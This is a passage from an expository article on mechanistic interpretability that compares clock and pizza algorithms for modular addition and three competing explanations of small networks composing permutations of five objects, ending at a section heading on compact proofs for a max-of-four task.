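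The network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative numbers with zero, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most 0.17. Taking the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates and subtracting gives approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b),

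and the same operation on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Combining these with cos wc and sin wc, as the clock does, gives the pizza's score for c:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 10 and 5 is (−0.183, −0.183), which is at an angle of 225° and 0.26 from the centre. Doubling 225° gives 450°, or 90°, so the answer is 3 again. The midpoint for 1 and 2 is at 45°, which also doubles to 90°, but it is 0.97 from the centre. The pizza therefore gives the right answer a score of 0.26 for the first pair and 0.97 for the second, while the clock gives it 1 for both.

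The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but modulo 59 the factor can still fall to 0.027. Networks reduce this problem by using several frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

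### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms can answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues therefore built one measure from the logits and another from their gradients.

*Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answer's logit within groups of pairs that share the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. In an ideal pizza, the logit depends only on the difference, so there is no spread within groups and the result is 0. An ideal clock gives the same logit for every pair, which makes the ratio 0/0, but the measure works because the logits of real clock networks vary for other reasons. The researchers' typical pizza network scored 0.17 and their typical clock network scored 0.85.

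*Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a small change to a's embedding has the same effect on a logit as the same change to b's. The effects are the same in the pizza algorithm because it uses only the sum of the two embeddings. They generally differ in the clock algorithm, where the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The pizza network scored 99.4% and the clock network 33.4%, based on random samples of 100 combinations of a, b and c.

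The researchers also compared the formulas directly by isolating one circle of the pizza network at a time and fitting each formula to all 205,379 logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the clock formula about 75%. The two formulas overlap, so the 75% doesn't show that the network is partly a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each explains 81% of the variance in the other's logits. A high percentage for one formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it until someone has tried the other.

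Using these measures, Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention was gradually strengthened. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, and one very wide network used the pizza algorithm even with completely ordinary attention. Many networks used neither algorithm, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles.

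This result limits the clock account by overturning the expectation that similar networks trained on the same task would use the same algorithm. It does not refute the account for the modulus-113 network, where the clock was found. Zhong's team did not re-examine that network, and they found clocks in other networks that resembled it.

### Is a complete table an explanation?

Both accounts left the neurons as a black box. Researchers knew from running every input that the layer of neurons in a pizza network takes in a half-angle and outputs a full angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call such a record of inputs and outputs "a null interpretation" of the layer, because it leaves out how the layer works.

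Their argument uses a measure of understanding from Gross and colleagues, in which the less computation it takes to verify a claim about a network, the more the claim has captured of how the network works. Someone who understands why a layer doubles angles should be able to confirm that it does from the weights. Running all p² inputs would also check the claim, but it requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

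This is persuasive about the inside of the layer, but the table is still useful because it shows that the pizza formula accurately describes all 205,379 logits. Yip and colleagues also use brute force to check how good their own explanation is.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Researchers studied 151 transformers with constant attention, all trained to add modulo 59, and described one in detail. That model uses four frequencies, and nearly every neuron belongs to just one of them. For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and more than 98% of the variance in its output weights.

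Ignoring a factor that depends on a − b, each neuron receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where φ is the neuron's *phase*, and replaces the negative part of this wave with zero. It then adds to the logit of each c in proportion to cos(wc + ψ), where ψ is its output phase. Yip and colleagues plotted the two phases of every neuron and found that ψ is almost exactly 2φ. For one frequency, a straight-line fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also found phases all the way round the circle.

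With infinitely many neurons at evenly spread phases, the sum of their contributions would become an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock's score, and putting back the factor for a − b turns it into the pizza's. The doubled phase is essential. If the output phase were φ instead of 2φ, the integral would be proportional to cos(wc − w(a + b)/2), which peaks at half the sum.

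An integral is the area under a curve, and the standard way to estimate it is to add up the areas of thin rectangles. In this account, each neuron is one rectangle. Its phase sets the rectangle's position along the curve, its activation and output wave set the height, and the size of its weights sets the width. Even a few rectangles give a reasonable estimate. For the right answer to 0 + 0, the area should be 0.667. Twelve evenly spaced neurons give 0.715, and sixteen give 0.693. The real network has over a hundred neurons for a typical frequency, but they are unevenly spaced.

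When the researchers checked this estimate on all inputs, it differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They then derived a limit on the error without running the inputs. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so within a rectangle the curve can't differ from the rectangle's height by more than twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases over the neurons, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives one limit that holds for every a, b and c. The number of steps needed to calculate it grows with the number of neurons plus p. Running the inputs instead would mean computing 512 activations for each of 3,481 pairs, or about 1.8 million activations.

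| Frequency | Error measured on all inputs | Limit derived from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a limit below 1 is somewhat informative. The limits are still about ten times the real errors or more, which Yip and colleagues attribute to an incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. They also compare the limits with a naive one of 0.85, against which 0.70 seems a modest improvement. The limits apply to the error in the integral, so they don't guarantee that the network answers any particular pair correctly.

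The account fits many, but not all, of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Of those 100, 78 showed clear phase doubling at every frequency they used, and 54 had phases that the researchers counted as roughly evenly spread.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, independently found doubled and evenly spread phases in networks that add modulo 23. They also changed the neurons' rule after training to test what the neurons contribute. The usual rule, max(0, x), equals half of x plus half of |x|. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| alone but fell to 4%, the same as guessing, with x alone. This matches the integral, in which the x half cancels out over a full circle of phases and only the |x| half can double the angle.

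Phases can even reveal an algorithm that is not apparent from the network's answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks trained with so many wrong labels that they answered only 0.40% of questions correctly. A complete table of their answers would have suggested that they had learned nothing useful. Yet idealised versions built from the phases extracted from these networks answered 95.8% correctly.

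### Pizza inside, clock outside

The networks that Yip and colleagues studied have constant attention, so they should use the pizza algorithm. But in the network they examined most closely, the clock formula fitted the logits better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. When they counted only the part of the logits that comes from the |x| half of the neurons' rule, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85.

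They traced the difference to a weaker second wave in each neuron. Its frequency is usually twice the main one, and its phase is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. Working through the integral again with this wave gives an extra contribution to the score, proportional to

−cos w(a − b) × cos w(a + b − c).

A second wave at double the frequency helps the pizza algorithm where it is weakest, on pairs of numbers opposite each other on the circle. Doubling the frequency puts both numbers at the same point, so their midpoint is no longer at the centre. The 12-hour clock shows the effect if the second wave has a strength of 0.4, a value chosen here for illustration.

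| Sum | Pizza score of the right answer | Second wave at full strength | Pizza plus 0.4 of the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 0.97 | −0.87 | 0.62 |
| 0 + 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 2 + 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The pizza scores run from 0 to 0.97, and the corrected ones from 0.40 to 0.71. The logits now depend much less on a − b, so they look more like a clock's, although no part of the network multiplies the two inputs as a clock does. A high distance irrelevance therefore isn't proof of a clock.

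Zhong and colleagues had already seen these extra circles, which they called "accompanying pizzas", but the circles hardly mattered in their main pizza network. Without them, accuracy was still 99.7%, or about ten wrong pairs out of 3,481. Zhong's team suspected that the extra circles had been useful early in training and were then pruned by *weight decay*, which shrinks weights during training. Yip's team used a much smaller weight decay, 0.01 instead of 2, which may be why their second waves survived.

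### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus splits into factors that share no divisor greater than 1, as 12 splits into 3 and 4. For example, to add 10 and 5 modulo 12, we can start with their remainders after division by 3. These are 1 and 2, which add to 0 modulo 3, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. Their remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 1, which add to 3, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 3, the only number on both lists.

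Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers with the same remainder. A circle can represent cosets directly. On a 12-hour clock with a frequency of 4, each step is 120°, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 all land on the same point.

A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so every frequency puts each number at a separate point on the circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset* as a run of neighbours on the circle. Modulo 59 with a frequency of 17, for example, numbers that differ by 7 are adjacent, so the nearest neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17, followed by 55 and 24. A neuron at this frequency responds to a run of these neighbours. Another frequency groups 10 with different numbers, and only the right answer is near the middle of the group at every frequency.

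The exact theorem needs few factors, since a number n has at most about log n of them, and the approximate version needs similarly few frequencies. The researchers proved that if m frequencies are chosen at random, the right answer beats all others by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of 59, five frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.5 with 90% probability (δ = 0.1). For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough for a lead of 0.9. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

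The researchers tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Before negative values are set to zero, nearly every first-layer neuron computes the sum of a sine wave in a and a sine wave in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy in many of the networks. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. The researchers conjecture that networks will also learn coset-like circuits for other operations of this kind, including combining permutations.

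The template unifies clock and pizza circuits in how they combine frequencies. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the output adds up the evidence. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two circuits can compute a given frequency in very different ways. The original accounts already described both circuits as combining frequencies like this, so the template is compatible with the difference Zhong's team reported. It is also so broad that it's hard to say which network using waves would count against it, apart from one that needed many more frequencies.

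In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim that is easier to refute: the clock as Zhong's team described it does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded Zhong's team's published clock network and looked at the inputs to its first-layer neurons on all 3,481 pairs. For the frequency they show, the pairs filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas a clock should have put them on a circle. They then trained 703 networks of each type and found that neurons respond most strongly to similar sets of pairs in networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention, usually pairs where a and b are close on the circle.

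Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed gradient symmetricity on all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, where Zhong's team had sampled 100. Neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separated the two types of network, but on average the types differed significantly on both measures, and the gap in gradient symmetricity was large. They also report that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention do combine the inputs in the multiplied form that a clock requires. These networks seem to be mostly pizza-like in their first layer, with some multiplication added by attention.

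All of those networks add modulo 59, so the original modulus-113 network remains untested on this point, and the evidence about it is mixed. Nanda and colleagues fitted its neurons with products of waves, which suggests a clock. But they did this after negative values had been cut off, and that step creates products even from plain waves. On the other hand, they found that two of its four attention heads (separate units of the attention part) compute approximate products before the neurons receive any input.

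Work from 2026 has not resolved the dispute. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports the Chinese Remainder account as a claim, and He and colleagues cite the account without testing it. The phases they measured agree with the account's picture of first-layer neurons, but would agree equally well with the integral. *Grokking Can Be Steered* comes closer to a test. Its networks had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, and adding the pizza formula to the clock formula improved the fit to their logits by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits. The networks' logits look like a clock's, but Yip's networks show that a pizza with a strong enough second wave can produce nearly the same logits.

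## Permutation groups and three accounts of one network

Combining two rearrangements of five objects usually gives a different result if their order is swapped, unlike adding two numbers. Three research teams have published different explanations of how a small network learns to combine rearrangements, even though they studied the same task with the same kind of network and each could run it on all 14,400 inputs.

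### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A *permutation* rearranges objects among numbered places. We can write one as a list of destinations, so 213 moves the object in place 1 to place 2, moves the object in place 2 to place 1, and leaves the object in place 3 alone. To combine two permutations a and b into ab, we carry out b first and then a. For example, let a = 213 and b = 321. The object in place 1 moves to place 3 and stays there, the one in place 2 stays and then moves to place 1, and the one in place 3 moves to place 1 and then to place 2, so ab = 312. Carrying out a first and then b gives ba = 231.

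The six permutations of three objects form a *group*, called S₃, because combining any two gives another of the six and each has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S₅.

A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, 123 and 213 form a subgroup. Both leave the object in place 3 where it is, and so does any combination of them. If we follow each member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation, the results form a *coset*. Following 123 and 213 with 321 gives 321 and 231, which both move the object in place 3 to place 1. The six permutations split into three such cosets, according to where the object in place 3 goes. If the fixed permutation comes first instead, the cosets group permutations by which object ends up in place 3. So if we know the coset, we know how one object moves, which is part of the answer.

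A *representation* assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their combination. The most obvious representation puts a 1 in row i and column j if the object in place j moves to place i, and a 0 everywhere else.

| | Matrix for 213 | Matrix for 321 | Product (the matrix for 312) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
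| Row 2 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |

All of these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so that direction carries no information about the permutation. Removing it leaves a plane in which the three places become the corners of an equilateral triangle and the six permutations become the triangle's rotations and reflections. This smaller representation, called the *standard* representation, is *irreducible*, meaning that it doesn't split any further. For five objects, it consists of 4 × 4 matrices that shuffle five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

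S₅ has seven irreducible representations. The simplest useful one is the *sign*, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number.

### Three lists of numbers per neuron

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network on 40% of the pairs from S₅ and tested it on all the others. It has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Nothing before that layer mixes the two inputs, so each neuron computes

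max(0, L(a) + R(b)),

where L(a) depends only on the permutation a and R(b) only on b. The neuron then adds this activation, multiplied by a weight U(c), to the logit of each possible answer c.

Three lists of 120 numbers therefore describe a neuron completely, and 128 × 360 = 46,080 numbers describe the layer. The three explanations are claims about patterns in these lists.

### Multiplying matrices

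Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix for ab, and compares the result with each possible answer c. It does this by multiplying by the matrix for the inverse of c and taking the *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

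In the standard representation, this trace is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus one. The right answer matches ab in all five places and scores 4. The ten closest wrong answers match in three places and score 2. Each differs from the right answer by one swap, so it has the opposite sign, and adding the sign's score widens the gap.

The team compared this prediction with the logits for all 14,400 pairs, about 1.7 million numbers. The logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard representation's scores, 0.509 with the sign's, and zero with those of any other representation. The two sets of scores are uncorrelated, so together they explain 0.767² + 0.509², or about 85%, of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the part of the logits that these scores explain lowered the loss by 70%.

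Entries of the standard and sign matrices accounted for essentially all the variance in L and R and 94% of the variance in U. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign, and 2 were never active.

The evidence for the multiplication was less direct. In the standard neurons, the matrix for ab explained 11.3% of the variance in activation, while the separate matrices for a and b explained 76.7%. But removing the ab part raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 that a network would get by giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the a and b parts made no difference. The researchers could also recover the matrices for ab from the activations almost exactly.

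These tests show that the neurons' output contains the matrix for ab in a form the network uses. Like the early work on modular addition, they don't explain how neurons that only add two numbers and cut off negative values could produce a matrix product.

The team also trained 50 copies from different random starting weights. The copies used different sets of representations, most often the sign and the standard. The researchers could not explain why the standard representation appeared much more often than another one with matrices of the same size.

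### Matching cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but concluded instead that each neuron tests whether ab belongs to a particular coset.

Suppose a neuron tests whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5. For this to happen, b must move the object to some place, and a must then move whatever is in that place to place 5. Places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Let R(b) be minus the value of the place where b puts the object, and let L(a) be the value of the place whose contents a moves to place 5. If the two places match, L(a) + R(b) is zero.

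Suppose b moves the object to place 2, so that R(b) = −2. If a fills place 5 from place 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron is silent. If a fills it from place 1, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron is active, which rules out a match. But if a fills it from place 4, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4, and the neuron is silent even though the places don't match. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in these cases, so the two activations add up to |L(a) + R(b)|.

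An active neuron lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5, relative to the rest. These permutations form a coset. Each of the 25 combinations of a starting place and a destination has its own coset, and every permutation belongs to five of them. Only the right answer avoids a penalty in all five.

The researchers noticed the pattern when they plotted one neuron's values and saw a few tight clusters. S₅ has 156 subgroups, few enough to test every one against every neuron. For each subgroup, they summed the variance of the neuron's values within the cosets and divided the total by the variance over all 120 permutations. A score of 0 means that the neuron has a single value on each coset, and a score of 1 or more means that the cosets don't help describe it. They ran the search on 128 networks for S₅ and a similar one on 100 networks for permutations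 of six objects. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for at least one subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below one millionth.

This search covers every possible explanation of one kind, so it is exhaustive in a different sense from running every input. It can find the best subgroup for a neuron, but it can't show that the neuron also fits another kind of explanation.

Ablations supported the account. When the researchers removed all neurons that scored 1 or more, 126 of the 128 networks for S₅ kept the same accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. With a stricter cut-off of 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still answered everything correctly, although accuracy collapsed in many other networks.

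### What the coset team could not replicate

Stander and colleagues looked for the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. Apart from the sign, which is a single number, they found no evidence that the network stores a lookup table of matrices or that its hidden layer multiplies them. They did find that the neurons' values concentrate on particular representations and that the logits correlate with the traces, but they explained both as side effects of cosets.

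The example neuron shows how one list of numbers can fit both accounts. In the 5 × 5 matrix for b, the first column has a single 1, in the row for the place to which b moves the object in place 1. Multiplying the entries of that column by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 and adding the results gives R(b). So a list that depends only on the coset is also a weighted sum of matrix entries, which is what Chughtai and colleagues found in the weights.

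The logits are ambiguous for a similar reason. The trace in the standard representation equals the number of places where ab and c agree, minus one. Each agreement corresponds to a coset that contains both ab and c, so counting shared cosets gives a score that is one higher.

Stander and colleagues also found patterns that the matrix multiplication account does not predict. The clearest was the concentration on cosets, since a weighted sum of matrix entries can take a different value on nearly every permutation. Neurons for the same coset also had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81 between their U lists. The correlation was close to zero for neurons with different subgroups of the same type, such as one that fixes place 1 and one that fixes place 2, although such neurons often use the same representation.

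But the coset account was also incomplete. Stander and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't explain why each neuron used only one representation, even though the cosets of most subgroups of S₅ involve several.

### Interventions on a network without cosets

To test the account causally, Stander and colleagues changed the trained networks in ways that should either break the cancellation of L(a) and R(b) or leave it intact. Swapping the L and R lists or reversing the sign of one list should break it. Reversing both signs should do no harm. Replacing max(0, x) with |x| should help, because a single neuron would then detect every mismatch. The team also added random noise to the sums and predicted that noise with an average of 1 would do more harm than noise with an average of −1, because the positive noise would activate neurons that should be silent.

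All of these predictions came true. Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The table gives averages over 128 networks of each kind.

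| Change | S₅ accuracy | S₅ loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange L and R | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.00000197 | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of L | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of R | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Use \|x\| instead of max(0, x) | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
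| Noise, average 0, spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.00000296 | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Noise, average 0, spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Noise, average 1, spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise, average −1, spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The sizes of the effects differ, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but each change has the same kind of effect in both groups. The interventions are therefore only weak evidence for cosets. A failed prediction would have counted heavily against the account, but networks that use another algorithm can pass the same tests.

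Stander and colleagues described exact cosets of real subgroups, but the interventions don't distinguish these from the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues later proposed. A defender of cosets could reply that networks for a prime modulus use approximate cosets, but that would support only a looser account than the one Stander and colleagues gave.

The tests are also coarse, because every change affects the whole layer at once. An interchange intervention could test a more specific prediction, such as what happens when one neuron receives the value for "b moves the object to place 4" in a run where b moves it to place 2.

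### Sets of points that the permutations shuffle

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that includes both earlier ones. They call it a *ρ-set*, after ρ (rho), the usual symbol for a representation. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only shuffle, so multiplying any vector in the set by any of the matrices gives a vector in the set. The corners of the triangle for S₃ are one example. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest such set is the five evenly spaced points.

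In this account, each neuron has two points from the set, p and q, and a further vector v. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, its three lists are, apart from their scale,

L(a) = p · ρ(a)v, R(b) = −v · ρ(b)q, U(c) = −p · ρ(c)q.

The example neuron for the coset account fits this form. Here p is the point for place 5, q is the point for place 1, and v corresponds to the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

Wu and colleagues proved that a single list must have this form if it is both a weighted sum of entries from one irreducible representation and constant on cosets. So each earlier team had found a real property of the individual lists. The new claims are about how the lists fit together. The output weights U depend on the same two points as L and R, every pair of points has its own neuron or group of neurons, the total strength is equal across pairs, and v is the same for all of them.

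These conditions explain how the layer works as a whole. With five points there are 25 pairs, but for a given answer c only five of them matter, one for each object. For each object, b puts it in some place i, and a would have to fetch it from some place j for the final arrangement to match c. The neuron for that object subtracts max(0, v_j − v_i) from the score. As the object varies, i and j each run through all five places, so the differences v_j − v_i add up to zero. The positive differences therefore make up exactly half of the total distance, and apart from a constant the score of c is

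−½ × (the sum of |v_j − v_i| over the five objects).

The right answer has j = i for every object and scores 0. If the five values of v are all different, every other answer scores less. With the example values, an answer that swaps two neighbouring places scores −2, and one that swaps places 1 and 5 scores −8. The sum over all 25 neurons therefore identifies the right answer, even though a single inactive neuron is ambiguous.

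The formula also explains why replacing max(0, x) with |x| lowers the loss. The replacement removes the factor of one half and so doubles every score, which roughly squares a loss that is already small. The loss of the modulo-53 networks fell from 0.0711 to 0.0045, while squaring would give 0.0711² ≈ 0.0051.

The sizes of the ρ-sets help explain which representations Chughtai and colleagues found in their 50 networks. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, so the number of neurons grows with the square of the set's size. The sign representation is an exception, since it needs only two neurons and a fixed adjustment to the logits.

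| Representation | Size of matrices | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 × 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five-dimensional, second | 5 × 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 |

The standard representation and its product with the sign have matrices of the same size, but the standard one needs a quarter as many neurons and appeared much more often. None of the 50 networks used the six-dimensional representation, which would need 400 neurons when the layer has only 128. The second five-dimensional representation sometimes appeared even though it would need 144 neurons, so networks may also work with incomplete circuits.

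### A hundred networks and three programs

Matrix multiplication, coset matching and ρ-sets all give the correct permutation for each of the 14,400 pairs, so a complete table of inputs and outputs is consistent with all three.

The accounts can predict different logits, though. The matrix formula gives the same score to every answer that is one swap away from the right one, while the example ρ-set circuit gives those answers scores from −2 to −8. Chughtai and colleagues' formula missed 15% of the variance, but they treated that part as noise because removing it did not change the loss.

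Wu and colleagues compared explanations by turning them into *compact proofs*, which guarantee a lower bound on accuracy with less computation than running every input. They trained 100 networks on S₅ and ran three programs on each. One ran all 14,400 pairs, another used the cosets of each neuron, and the third used the ρ-sets.

The ρ-set program first builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. In that network, an answer's logit depends only on how the answer differs from the right one, so a single run is enough to find the right answer's lead over the others on every pair. The program then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones on each pair. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must answer that pair correctly.

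| Program | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% (exact) | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% for every network | not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not given separately |

The ρ-set program is about three times as fast as running every pair, although its time excludes the search for each network's ρ-sets. The speedup has no practical value here, since computing the exact accuracy of these networks takes only 2.2 seconds. It matters only as a measure of understanding, which is how Yip and colleagues used speed in their work on modular addition.

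The guarantees average 50.4%, but about half the networks got one near 100% and nearly all the rest got 0%. The researchers selected the 55 networks behind the 91.7% by checking whether their weights matched the account, so that figure measures how well the proof works when the explanation holds, not how often it holds. The other 45 networks contributed nothing to the overall average, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%.

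### What the failed proofs revealed

All 100 networks answered correctly, and their neurons' lists fitted both earlier patterns. Someone who checked only those properties would have concluded that one explanation covered every network. Wu and colleagues looked more closely because the guarantees had failed, and found two ways in which networks departed from the ρ-set account.

In some networks, the vector v differed from neuron to neuron. The differences v_j − v_i then don't come from a single set of values, so the argument that they add up to zero fails. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Their vectors still all lay in a plane.

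Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral, but they have not shown this. Incomplete circuits were more common for groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group. The account did not fit 78 of the 100 networks trained on the even permutations of five objects and 48 of the 100 trained on permutations of four objects.

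Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks for S₅. They count the failures as a success for the method, since it gave no guarantee for networks they didn't understand. This is fair, but fitting the account didn't ensure a strong guarantee. Only 45 of the 100 networks got a guarantee of at least 95%, so about ten that seemed to fit the account got a weaker one.

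The coset account's score of 0% is a *vacuous* bound. "At least 0%" is true of any network, so the score doesn't contradict the account. It may only mean that the proof was too cautious. Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a program, and they accept that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in doing so.

In this case, they could identify what the coset account was missing. It requires L(a) and R(b) to cancel when ab is in the coset, but doesn't specify how far from zero their sum must be otherwise. If many other pairs also gave sums close to zero, the network would make mistakes. The account also requires the output weights to be lower on the coset than elsewhere, but doesn't specify by how much. The program had to assume the worst case for both, and the guaranteed lead of the right answer was then too small to cover the possible differences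 between the idealised and real networks.

The account also leaves out the *bias*, a large fixed number that the network adds to each logit. To test the account fairly, Wu and colleagues trained more networks without a bias, but the coset program still guaranteed nothing. The comparison included no program for the matrix account, which doesn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

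So the 0% shows that the coset account, as Wu and colleagues formalised it, is too incomplete to guarantee any accuracy. It doesn't show that the neurons ignore cosets, and the ρ-set account implies that they separate cosets.

### Work since 2025

Later papers describe the dispute in different ways. According to McCracken and colleagues, the coset work refuted the claim that networks use the matrix algorithm for every group. The evidence from the 100 networks doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the matrix entries are present in the weights and the disagreement is about how the network combines them. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?*, from November 2026, cites the dispute more cautiously, as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned.

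Theory now supports part of the ρ-set account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar network trained on the complete table for any finite group. They proved that training from random starting weights almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The weights in each of the neuron's three lists also become a rank-one matrix, the simplest form the representation allows, and the output weights line up with the product of the input weights. Wu and colleagues had observed all three patterns in their neurons.

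The proof applies to neurons that square their input, and it uses an approximation that holds while the logits are small. For commutative groups, such as modular addition, He and colleagues also describe how the neurons combine to give the right answer. Their theorem for groups like S₅ applies to each neuron separately. It doesn't establish that the neurons share one vector v or that they cover every pair of points, the conditions that failed in the unexplained networks.

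In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that their two-layer networks, when started from very small weights, learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group's members. Chughtai and colleagues had seen something similar in their main network, which learned the sign representation after about 250 rounds of training and the standard representation after about 50,000.

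*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) looks for traces of concepts such as subgroups and commutativity in networks trained only to combine group elements. As with the probes of Geiger and colleagues, finding such traces doesn't show that the network uses the information.

The Coxeter study moves to an infinite group, where nobody can run every input. It drew conjectures from a trained model's solution and proved two of them without using the model. The proofs cover the whole group, but they don't show whether the model relies on the facts they establish.

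## The largest of four numbers and proofs shorter than brute force

The compact proofs that exposed gaps in the S₅ explanations use a method that Gross and colleagues developed on a simpler task. They trained networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, so the correct output for 5, 41, 17, 30 is 41. They then asked how far an explanation of a network could reduce the work of running all 16,777,216 possible sequences.

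### Attend to the largest, then copy it

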